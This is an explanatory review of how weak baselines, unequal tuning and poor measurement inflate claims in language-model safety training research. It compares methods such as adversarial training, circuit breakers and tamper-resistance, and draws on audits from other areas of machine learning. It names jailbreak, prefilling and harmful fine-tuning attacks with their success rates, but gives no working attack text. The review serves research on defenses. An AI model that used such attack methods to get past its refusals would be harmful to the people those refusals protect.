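# Weak baselines and inflated efficiency claims in research on AI safety training

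## What a comparison between safety training methods claims

Safety training is any training meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests, resist attacks or behave as its developers intend. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. A paper that proposes a new method nearly always supports it by comparing it with a baseline, which is either an older method or the same model without the new method applied. Much of the paper's case depends on that comparison, because readers can't judge a success rate or a training cost without knowing how the alternative would have done. Such comparisons can mislead unintentionally, and audits in other areas of machine learning have found many misleading ones.

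Here is an invented abstract of a familiar type:

> We introduce FERN, a safety training method. On a chat model with 8 billion parameters, FERN cuts the attack success rate from 24% under adversarial training to 9%, at a tenth of the cost and with no loss of helpfulness.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge decides which answers count as harmful, and the judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. For FERN's claim to hold, all of the following must be true:

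- The same judge marked both methods' answers to the same requests.
- Both methods met an equally strong attacker. That requires an equal attack budget, meaning the compute, queries or training steps that the attacker may spend. It also requires adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or tunes with knowledge of the defence.
- Both methods started from the same undefended model, that is, the same model without the safety method under test. A rate of 24% is impressive if the undefended model stood at 90%, and much less so if it stood at 26%.
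- The researchers tuned the older method as hard as their own. Hyperparameters are the settings someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the number of steps. The tuning budget is the number of settings the researchers try, or the compute they spend trying them, before they pick the result to report.
- FERN's model still answers harmless questions. Over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, often goes along with a low attack success rate.
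- The two costs cover the same work in the same unit. One such unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation; the total over a run does not depend on the hardware, while hours on a graphics processor (GPU) do. The most telling figure is cost to target: the compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of safety while keeping a fixed level of usefulness.
- The gap of 15 points is larger than luck would produce. The training seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a run, and changing it shows how much results vary by chance.
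- No plainer method does just as well.

### The methods that recur

Refusal fine-tuning is the plainest of them. Researchers take a finished model and continue its training on harmful requests paired with safe answers, so that the safe answers become more probable. The computing is cheap, and much of the effort goes into the examples: Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used three different language models to generate the requests, the harmful answers and the refusals. (Their version also trains the model away from the harmful answers.)

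Preference training needs two answers to each request, a preferred one and a rejected one. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, both relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The extra work is running the frozen copy to score the answers and labeling which answer is preferred. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice as relying on human annotations of safe and unsafe responses.

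At each step of adversarial training, an attack alters the model's inputs or internal states to draw out a harmful answer, and the model then learns to answer safely despite the alteration. The attack must run repeatedly because the model keeps changing, and these runs use most of the compute.

R2D2, which *HarmBench* (2024) introduced, does this with text. Its attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of a request. One search against a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves eight of them slightly before each model update. Even so, 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

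A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks the model by changing those numbers directly, within a set distance, instead of searching over text. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that each CAT attack took 10 forward passes (running the model) and 10 backward passes (working out how to change the numbers), compared with 2,565 forward and 5 backward for R2D2. The ten attack steps still make training roughly ten times slower than training without an attack.

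Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the nudges to the internal states that the model computes between input and output. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once and trained the model to refuse anyway. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step attack still accounts for about two-thirds of LAT's computation.

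Circuit breaker training does not use an attacker. One version, representation rerouting, pushes the model's internal states on harmful text away from the original model's states, while holding its states on ordinary text in place. Zou and colleagues trained small add-on weights for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one A100. The method instead depends on having harmful text that puts a well-behaved model into a harmful state.

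Methods in the last group are meant to stop people who download a model's weights from removing its refusals through further training. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists Vaccine, RepNoise, Booster and TAR among the defences against harmful fine-tuning and related attacks. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates an attack before each update by running 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model would still favour refusals. A hundred updates therefore require 6,400 simulated attacker steps. The training used eight A100 GPUs and a shortcut that treats the points along one simulated attack as if they were many separate attacks.

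### Three different claims

"Lower attack success with a tenth of the compute" can mean that a method is better at equal compute, that it needs less compute for equal quality, or that it is better and also needs less compute. These claims need different evidence because most of these methods have settings that trade safety against compute or general capability. Lengthening TAR's simulated attack from 8 steps to 64 made its safeguard hold out longer against a 1,000-step attacker, but took more compute. Raising the weight TAR gives to resisting tampering from 1 to 4 lowered the attacked model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered its general knowledge score from 62.5% to 54.7%. A single published result for such a method shows only one of the possible trade-offs, at settings its developers chose.

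The clearest evidence that one method is better than another for the same training time comes from matching them on one measure and comparing them on another. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) does roughly this for ER-CAT, a variant of continuous adversarial training (CAT) with an extra penalty on the embeddings. Models trained with ER-CAT kept more usefulness than CAT models at the same robustness, and were more robust at the same usefulness. ER-CAT took 100 to 200 seconds longer to train, so the training times were close but not equal. A stricter comparison would give CAT the same extra time.

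Showing that a training method uses less computation at equal quality is harder than it looks. He et al. cut the FLOPs of each LAT training step by 29.6% on average in text classifiers, but they acknowledge that this came "at a moderate cost in robustness", so the saving was at somewhat lower quality. By their own estimate, each of LAT's eight attack steps takes about a twelfth of the computation, so ordinary LAT with four attack steps would save about a third without any new technique. The new method should therefore be compared with LAT that has its attack shortened until both use the same amount of computation.

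In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) say that programs that solve the equations of fluid flow should be compared at equal accuracy or equal runtime. Without this rule, one could claim a large speedup just by running the same program at a less accurate setting. Cost to target applies the rule to training. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) shows why the target must be fixed. It plots two training runs of one image classifier whose error curves cross several times, so which run is faster depends on the target chosen.

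The boldest claim is that a method gives better results with less computing. Xhonneux and colleagues report that their CAT model balances robustness and usefulness better than R2D2 with over 299 times less computing, measured by total forward and backward passes. In a test of 40 requests, PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 4 times against CAT (10%) and 16 times against R2D2 (40%). CAT did slightly worse than R2D2 on the standard tests of usefulness.

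*MixAT* (2025), which adds CAT's nudges to paraphrased requests, claims greater robustness, higher usefulness and the lowest training cost. The robustness gain is large. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, at least one attack in the paper's suite succeeded on 15% of requests with MixAT, against 67.5% or more with CAT and 77.5% with R2D2. The usefulness claim depends on the test. On Llama 3 8B, MixAT scored slightly higher than CAT on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test (59.1 to 58.0), but clearly lower on MT-Bench, a conversation test (55.6 to 65.7).

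The choice of baseline can change which claim a paper makes. Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT model used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, or about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, and was mostly as robust or more so. But it used nine times as many passes as their refusal fine-tuning. Compared with that baseline, LAT is more robust but uses more compute, which fits none of the three claims, though the extra robustness may well justify the extra compute.

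### Four ways for a baseline to be weak

McGreivy and Hakim call a baseline weak when the comparison underestimates its performance. A win on both efficiency and quality deserves particular suspicion, because a badly tuned method usually loses on both to a well-tuned copy of itself. In safety training, researchers may underestimate the baseline by tuning, implementing, or measuring it badly, or they may leave out the most relevant baseline altogether.

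Bad tuning is often the result of neglect. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) describes the usual pattern, in which researchers search carefully for the best settings for their own method and run its rivals on defaults. Researchers acting in good faith can also tune a method badly, because the best settings can change with the network. In an experiment in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, the optimizer Nesterov beat AdamW on an image task, with a test error of 3.8% against 4.1%. After a small change to the network, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3% while AdamW's barely moved. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training brought Nesterov's error back to 3.8%, again lower than AdamW's, so a comparison that kept the old settings would have picked the wrong optimizer. Comparisons with CAT are open to the same mistake, since Xhonneux and colleagues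 expected considerably better results "through better hyperparameter selection alone". A later paper that beats CAT at its published settings may have beaten a version that its inventors thought needed more tuning.

A baseline can also be faulty. After TAR's first release, its developers found that a dataset meant to preserve ordinary skills contained a significant amount of the hazardous material TAR was supposed to suppress, which had left the model open to attack through ordinary prompts. They cleaned the data and retrained, and the weakness no longer appeared. If a rival method had beaten the first release on such prompts, the data error would have explained its win. In other cases the cause is unknown. *MixAT* tests two copies of LAT on Llama 3 8B, a downloaded one and what appears to be a fresh training run. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests for the downloaded copy and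 on 67.5% for the other. Settings, code or chance could explain the gap. Any new method's advantage looks 27.5 points larger against the weaker copy than against the downloaded one.

Bad measurement may produce wrong numbers even when the models are fine. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran one attack, GCG, against one model, Llama 3.1 8B, under several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. With a system prompt in every run, the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the message format, the filter on allowed characters and the numerical precision. That spread is nearly as wide as FERN's advantage. Comparisons can also mix the effect of the method with that of the starting model. The refusal experiment in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* compares TAR on Llama 3 8B with R2D2 on Zephyr 7B and RepNoise on Llama 2 7B. A low score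 doesn't always mean a model is safe, either. Brugere and colleagues note that a harm classifier counts evasive, off-topic or garbled replies as safe, which favors whichever method damaged its model more.

A missing baseline is the hardest kind of weak baseline to notice, because nothing in the results table looks wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues included refusal fine-tuning as a baseline for latent adversarial training (LAT). They tested both against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The attack succeeded 48.8% of the time on undefended Llama 3 8B, 13.5% after refusal fine-tuning, and 6.8% with LAT. Refusal fine-tuning alone achieved 35 of the 42 points of reduction, and without that baseline readers would have credited LAT with all 42. For circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues list the released Mistral and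 Llama 3 chat models and an R2D2 model as baselines. On Llama 3, circuit breakers lowered the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. Those baselines don't show how much 20 minutes of ordinary refusal fine-tuning on the same harmful requests would have lowered it.

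## What audits in other parts of machine learning found

When researchers outside AI safety rechecked published comparisons and treated the older method as carefully as the new one, most of the claimed gains shrank, some disappeared, and a few held up. This section covers audits of language model optimizers, efficient fine-tuning, image classifiers designed to resist attack, mathematical reasoning, and physics and engineering calculations.

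### Unequal tuning

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. An optimizer is the rule that decides each step. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer, and papers proposing replacements have claimed to reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced much of that advantage to the baseline. Several of the papers had copied their AdamW settings from the 2020 language model GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, adjusting one of those settings, the learning rate (which scales the size of each step), made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer no better than well-tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast.

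Giving two methods identical settings doesn't ensure a fair comparison. For example, weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, works best at about 0.1 for the optimizer AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar one, so using either value for both leaves one of them badly tuned.

Wen and colleagues ran the same search for good settings on eleven optimizers, including AdamW, using models of 130 million to 520 million parameters. They then extrapolated the settings of the leading ones to 1.2 billion. They measured speed as a cost to target, counted in tokens, the word fragments a model trains on. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss L after training on D tokens:

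L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

Here α, B and β are fitted constants. The curve gives the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss as a rival optimizer, and the speedup is that number divided by the number of tokens the rival used.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and SOAP, work on whole matrices of weights instead of scaling each weight's update separately. Their speed advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and by then it no longer showed up in benchmark scores. After the longest runs at that size, AdamW averaged 67.15% across ten benchmarks and Muon 66.98%. SOAP's inventors were among the few who had searched separately for AdamW's best settings, and their claim of 1.4 times came closest to what the audit found.

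Problems elsewhere in an experiment can also undermine tuning, as happened with Sophia, another of the eleven. Its inventors did look for AdamW's best learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, and AdamW needed a much lower learning rate on that data than on properly shuffled data. In the audit, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

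Some papers also compared optimizers too early in training. A training run usually takes large steps at first and shrinks them towards the end. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip, sometimes more than once, while the steps are shrinking. This is probably because large steps make the weights fluctuate, which adds to the loss partway through training. Smaller steps remove this extra loss, and some optimizers have more of it than others. Changing the weight decay alone could also make the loss fall faster early on but then level off, leaving a worse final result. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes Hyperball, a substitute for weight decay that holds the size of weight matrices fixed. Hyperball starts slightly behind ordinary weight decay and overtakes it as the learning rate falls, so a comparison made halfway through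 would have wrongly ranked weight decay higher.

The figure of 1.1 is disputed, because a new method can be badly tuned too. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out how each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay should change as a model grows. With those rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when the rules were wrong.

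Small tuning errors have such large effects because loss falls very slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute 1/α times as large. Estimates of α go as low as 0.05. At that value, a loss 2% too high makes a method appear to need about 40% more compute, enough to cancel a 1.4-fold advantage. The 2026 sequel found a gain of about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters, and 20 to 30% for Muon with Hyperball. Careful estimates at around this size therefore range from 1.1 to 1.4 times, well short of 2.

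Bad tuning is just as common in fine-tuning, which is closer to safety training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Zou and colleagues used for circuit breakers, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources than full fine-tuning. It keeps a layer's original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x, the layer computes Wx + γBAx, where γ is a scaling factor. The rank is the narrow dimension of A and B, and a higher rank means more weights to train.

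Papers introducing LoRA variants have reported large improvements, such as 37.2% for DoRA on commonsense questions and a further 40.0% over DoRA for LoFT. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked how 64 papers in this field chose their settings. Forty-six used a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

Lee and colleagues then re-tested nine LoRA variants alongside plain LoRA, on four models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. When each method used its own best learning rate, all ten reached peak scores within 1 to 2% of each other. On math problems with the smallest model, the best method beat the worst by 0.84 percentage points.

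Methods can need different learning rates because their losses curve differently. In classical theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature of the loss (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives), because large steps overshoot where the loss curves sharply. A variant called PiSSA starts training at a point where the loss curves more sharply than it does for plain LoRA, and in the same math experiment the two methods' best learning rates differed by a factor of ten. Plain LoRA underperforms at the low rate that suits PiSSA, so a paper that tests both at that rate may credit PiSSA with an improvement that would disappear if LoRA's rate were tuned.

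Some variants still did slightly better than plain LoRA at high ranks and slightly worse at low ones, or the other way round. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) independently reached much the same result. In more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants, well-tuned plain LoRA matched or beat most of them.

Training length is also a setting, as an example from the history of adversarial training shows. Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers. The attack changes an image very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and the robust error is the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a method called TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4%, which many researchers took as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training.

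*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tracked robust error throughout training. In one run of plain adversarial training, robust error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end because the classifier overfitted, improving on the attacked training images while getting worse on new ones. TRADES also overfitted, ending at 50.6% when run to completion. Its published error of 43.4% came from a model saved earlier in the run. When Rice and colleagues also used an earlier model from plain adversarial training, with the same network design and attack, its robust error was 42.3%, slightly lower than that of TRADES.

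This comparison has a flaw, since Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop training. To see how much this mattered, they trained a smaller network and chose when to stop using 1,000 training images they had set aside. The robust error was 46.9%, against 46.7% with the test images, so the flaw made little difference. One addition to plain training, extra unlabeled images, still helped when combined with early stopping, lowering the smaller network's robust error to 40.2%.

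In the optimizer audit, Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished runs, but in the image audit, Rice and colleagues show that a finished run can be the wrong one to compare. Researchers can account for both by giving each method its own planned length of training, within the same budget, and choosing that length using data they do not use for the final score.

### A starting model that scores too low

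In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the behavior that earns rewards more likely. The natural baseline is the same model before this training. If researchers underestimate how well that model performs, almost any training will seem to help. A math model can lose points because the prompt is in the wrong format, because the software cuts off long answers, or because the grading program fails to find the final answer. Training can fix these problems without making the model better at mathematics.

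In a blog post on incorrect baseline evaluations, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared the score each paper reported for the starting model with the developers' official score or a standardized re-test. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model.

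The best-known of the seven is *Spurious Rewards*, which reported the surprising result that random rewards can improve a model's mathematics. Random rewards reportedly raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. The starting score was 49.4% according to a summary of the paper by researchers at the chip company Graphcore, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, but 64.3% in a re-test. Measured from the higher score, the gains would be about 6.5 points for random rewards and 13.9 for correct ones.

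That subtraction is rough because it compares a starting model measured one way with trained models measured another, and a better test might have raised the trained models' scores too. Settling the matter would require testing both under the same conditions, so Chandak and colleagues asked that papers release their trained models and individual answers.

Later work supports the suspicion that the starting model had more ability than its baseline score showed. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that a "spurious prompt" raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over its default prompt, without any training. The paper found that random rewards did not help Llama or OLMo models. It suggests that they helped Qwen models by strengthening habits those models already had, such as writing out solutions in the style of computer code. If that is right, a large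 part of the gain came from drawing out existing ability.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) made the stricter comparison for publicly available models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran starting and trained models through the same software on the same type of hardware, with suitable prompts and answer lengths. For the smallest tests, they averaged ten runs. AIME, a competition for school students, has only 30 problems a year, so one problem moves the score by more than three points. The table shows some of their results as percentages of problems solved.

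| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math 7B (starting model)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

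The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, including AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, improved clearly on both years of AIME, so this kind of training can work and the audit could detect the gains.

Oat-Zero's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is also real, but the model improved by seven points on the 2024 AIME and by almost nothing on the 2025 one, which suggests that its developers had fitted their method to older tests. It also scored lower on MATH-500 than the version that Qwen's developers had made by instruction tuning, their standard training to follow instructions. A paper hides this when it compares its model only with the one it started from, much as a safety paper does when it leaves out a comparison with refusal fine-tuning. Open Reasoner Zero,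 a model based on the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B, did beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version on five of the six benchmarks.

### Slow solvers and unequal quality

Standard programs for the equations of fluid flow can take a long time, and a trained neural network can often return an approximate answer much sooner. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the two for speed, of which 76 claimed that machine learning won. They judged those 76 by two rules:

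1. **Compare at equal accuracy or equal runtime.** Researchers often timed their network against the same highly accurate solver that had produced its training data, although the network's answers were less accurate. A fair comparison speeds up the solver, for example by dividing space into a coarser grid, until the two methods match, or shows that any coarser grid would do worse than the network.
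2. **Compare with an efficient method.** Solvers for the same equation can differ in speed by orders of magnitude, and picking a good one takes expertise and effort.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one of the two rules. Three of them compared their network with a weak solver in the abstract and a stronger one in the results or the appendix. The articles that followed both rules tended to report smaller gains.

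McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline. Their baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original one in nine comparisons and beat the neural network in seven, which shows that breaking the rules could change which method won. Seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field, because they mostly chose highly cited articles on simple shapes.

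Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, adapted the rules to a branch of engineering. Topology optimization decides where to place material in a structure, for example to make it as stiff as possible. Their most detailed test measured the effect of each correction. The published times for a neural network called Optimize Any Topology implied that it was 134 times faster than the classical program. When Yang and Wang ran both programs on one workstation, the network was 78.6 times faster. They then replaced the classical program with efficient code for the same algorithm, and the network was 18.6 times faster. Finally, they counted only the time the efficient code took to match the quality of the network's design, and the network was 3.47 times faster.

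The last figure depends on what counts as a match. Yang and Wang had planned to compare stiffness alone, which gives a speedup of 1.72 times. After seeing the runs, they added a limit on the amount of material, because a design can become stiffer by using more material. Across both definitions and a larger set of problems, the network was 1.5 to 3.5 times faster.

A second neural method was up to 10.8 times faster than its developers' own classical code, but it took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as efficient code to reach the same quality. Of six further methods, two kept their advantage, one lost most of it, one turned out to be slower, and two could not be compared. One of the two that kept their advantage was still about 16,000 times faster at equal quality, but it was compared only with the classical code from its own article.

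Yang and Wang also checked a random sample of published articles, 28 of which claimed a speed advantage. Using language models as judges, they found that 8 of the 28 broke the first rule. In their own review, made after seeing those verdicts, they found 11. Seven of the first 8 articles had timed a neural network against a full classical run although the network's design was measurably worse.

No article demonstrably broke the second rule, but this is weak evidence that the baselines were good, because only one of the 28 articles named the equation solver it had used and 15 gave too little information to judge the baseline's efficiency. The two models that first read the articles also disagreed often. Their agreement was 0.35 on the first rule and 0.28 on the second, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Anyone who counts weak baselines using only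 the text of papers is likely to face the same difficulties.

### What carries over to safety training

Bad tuning explains the results on optimizers, LoRA and image classifiers, and bad measurement explains most of the results on reasoning. The two engineering audits cover more than one form of weakness. An article that breaks the first rule measures its baseline badly, because it compares times for answers of different quality. An article that breaks the second rule either leaves out the most relevant baseline or uses the right algorithm with slow code.

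A badly measured baseline is easier to find than a badly tuned one. Chandak and colleagues could spot bad measurement by comparing published tables. Bad tuning doesn't show up in that comparison, so Wen and colleagues had to train many models to expose it.

Percentages from other fields, such as the 79% found for fluid-flow articles, can't be used to estimate how many safety papers have weak baselines. The scores also differ in kind, because an optimizer's loss depends on the model and a fixed collection of text, while an attack success rate depends on the attacker as well.

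Two fluid solvers with the same error are equally accurate, but running the same attack for the same number of steps may not test two defences equally, because it may work against one and fail against the other. A defence can hide the signal that an attack follows without removing the underlying weakness, and Rice and colleagues note that stronger attacks defeated a number of image defences of this kind. In their own comparison, a slightly stronger version of the attack increased plain training's lead over TRADES from 1.1 percentage points to 1.8, with a robust error of 43.2% for plain training and 45.0% for TRADES. Image researchers can at least define exactly what the attacker may do, which here was to shift each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. But someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite a request in any way that language allows.

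The errors also tend to make defences look safer than they are, because a weak attack can miss harmful answers that a stronger one would find. An auditor who strengthens the attack must use it against both the new method and the baseline, since using it only against the new method would unfairly favour the baseline.

Tuning the baseline harder is not always enough either. When Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW, the improvement was real because loss fell on text outside the training data. But tuning a safety method against a single attack can select settings that stop that attack and little else. A baseline tuned this way could score better than a new method and still be less safe. Researchers can guard against this by keeping some attacks out of the tuning and using them only for the final comparison.

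## Choosing the baselines

The FERN abstract names a single baseline, adversarial training. Even if FERN's developers had tuned and measured that baseline perfectly, FERN's low attack success rate might have come from a starting model that was already hard to attack, from good training examples, or from a standard ingredient that FERN shares with older methods. Another older method might also do better. Each possibility needs its own comparison, and five baselines are enough for most papers.

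| Baseline | What the new method rules out by beating it |
|---|---|
| The undefended model | The starting model was already this safe |
| Refusal fine-tuning on the same data | The examples did the work, and the plainest way of training on them does as well |
| The new method with its novel part removed | The gain came from the method's standard ingredients |
| The strongest earlier method | A method at least as good already existed |
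| A trivial treatment, such as unrelated training or a random choice of data | Almost any training, or any choice of data, would have worked |

### The undefended model

Testing the undefended model requires no training, and its score limits how much a defence can improve. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) defended five chat models against transferred attacks, which an attacker develops on one model and then uses on another. The method pushes a model's internal states away from those of a second model, the anchor. With the defence, transferred attacks succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on every model. But they had succeeded only 0 to 6% of the time on four of the undefended models, so a useless defence would have scored nearly as well on those four. On the fifth, Mistral 7B, the success rate fell from 36% to about 1%.

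Even these gaps are slightly too wide, because the researchers checked the defended models' apparent failures by hand and removed false alarms, but used the software's unchecked results for the undefended models.

An attack that often succeeds against the undefended model is a better test of a defense. When Wertheizer and colleagues ran GCG directly on each model, it succeeded on 86% of requests for undefended Vicuna, 54% for Phi-3 and 42% for Qwen 1.5. AnchorRep lowered those rates to 54%, 42% and 10%. These reductions are much stronger evidence that the defense works than a fall from 2% to zero, and the remaining success rates show how far the defended models are from safe.

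### Refusal fine-tuning on the same data

A new safety method usually comes with its own collection of harmful requests. Refusal fine-tuning on the same collection shows how much the data helps without the method. In the prefilling test by Sheshadri and colleagues, this baseline accounted for most of the apparent benefit of latent adversarial training.

Plain refusal fine-tuning can be surprisingly good. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a model's refusals) paired with safe answers. They compared LoRA with ordinary training of all the weights, and also tried adding 12,000 general examples to the ordinary training. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with attack success on a set of jailbreak prompts called WildJailbreak:

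| Version | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 18.3 | 7.43 | 54.5 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.3 |
| All weights, safety and general data | 15.3 | 7.10 | 63.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.5 |

Training all the weights on safety data alone stopped nearly every attack but sharply lowered the knowledge score. Adding general data restored the knowledge score, but most of the attacks then worked again. LoRA did well on both measures. A paper could use any of the three as its baseline and accurately call it refusal fine-tuning, and a new method would look very good against either of the first two.

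LoRA's advantage was less clear on Mistral 7B, where attack success fell from 56.7% to 7.2% but MMLU also dropped by 3.5 points. The attacks were fixed sets of prompts, none tailored to the LoRA models, and the main comparison didn't measure over-refusal. Mou and colleagues also left out circuit breakers and similar methods, arguing that they may degrade a model's answers. The results make LoRA refusal fine-tuning a baseline worth including, but they can't show that it beats the omitted methods.

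More elaborate training isn't better on every measure either. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on three models: plain refusal fine-tuning, a form of preference training, and training on written-out reasoning about safety. The goal was refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components, don't reduce general ability, and can be corrected with small edits to the model. None of the methods met all three criteria.

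Running a simple baseline can also strengthen the case for a new method. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) introduces PACT, which protects a model's refusals during fine-tuning for another task. The paper tests PACT on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to classify news, with harmful examples mixed into the training data. The obvious simple baseline is to mix in safe examples as well. With 500 of them, the model still scored 15.7, 46.0 and 84.5 on three tests of harmfulness, compared with 2.6, 1.5 and 1.0 for PACT, though PACT lost three points of accuracy on the news task. The comparison shows that a little safe data would not have protected the model as well as PACT did.

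### The new method without its new part

Many safety methods add one new idea to several old ones. AnchorRep trains a model to lower a weighted sum of five terms:

L = γS + αR + βC + εK + δF

S, the new term, measures the similarity between the model's internal states and the anchor's. R is lower when the states on harmful requests point in a direction associated with refusing. C and K penalize changes to the model's internal states and to its answers on harmless prompts. F is ordinary refusal fine-tuning, which the method uses on models that initially refuse weakly. The Greek letters set how much each term counts.

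Wertheizer and colleagues describe the similarity term as the core security mechanism. But when they removed it on Mistral 7B by setting γ to zero, attack success was still 0%. Over-refusal rose by 32.4 points over the undefended model, compared with 4.1 for the full method. On this evidence, the similarity term makes the defence more usable, but the old terms are enough to stop the transferred attacks. Removing F, the refusal fine-tuning term, harmed safety the most. About 5 to 6% of attacks then succeeded, and 17.7% of answers to harmless prompts turned into gibberish.

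The 32.4 points may overstate the new term's contribution, because the other four weights stayed at values chosen for the full method, and the four old terms might have worked well with different weights. The effect of γ was also erratic. At about a quarter of its chosen value, over-refusal rose by 76.4 points, which was worse than removing the new term entirely. A fair baseline removes the new term and then tunes the remaining weights.

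The baseline should also differ from the full method in only one respect. Mou and colleagues added training data in three rounds, as a developer might when new jailbreaks appear. On Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA refusal fine-tuning ended with an attack success rate of 1.5%, against 8.7% for DPO on all the weights. These methods differ in how they use the examples and in which weights they train. A baseline using DPO with LoRA, which the researchers included in their single-round experiments, would have separated the two effects.

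### The strongest earlier method

Finding the strongest earlier method can take work. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined how the papers behind four defences had measured harmfulness, and found that no two papers shared any of three common tests. Published claims can also be far too high. *TamperBench* cites a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred.

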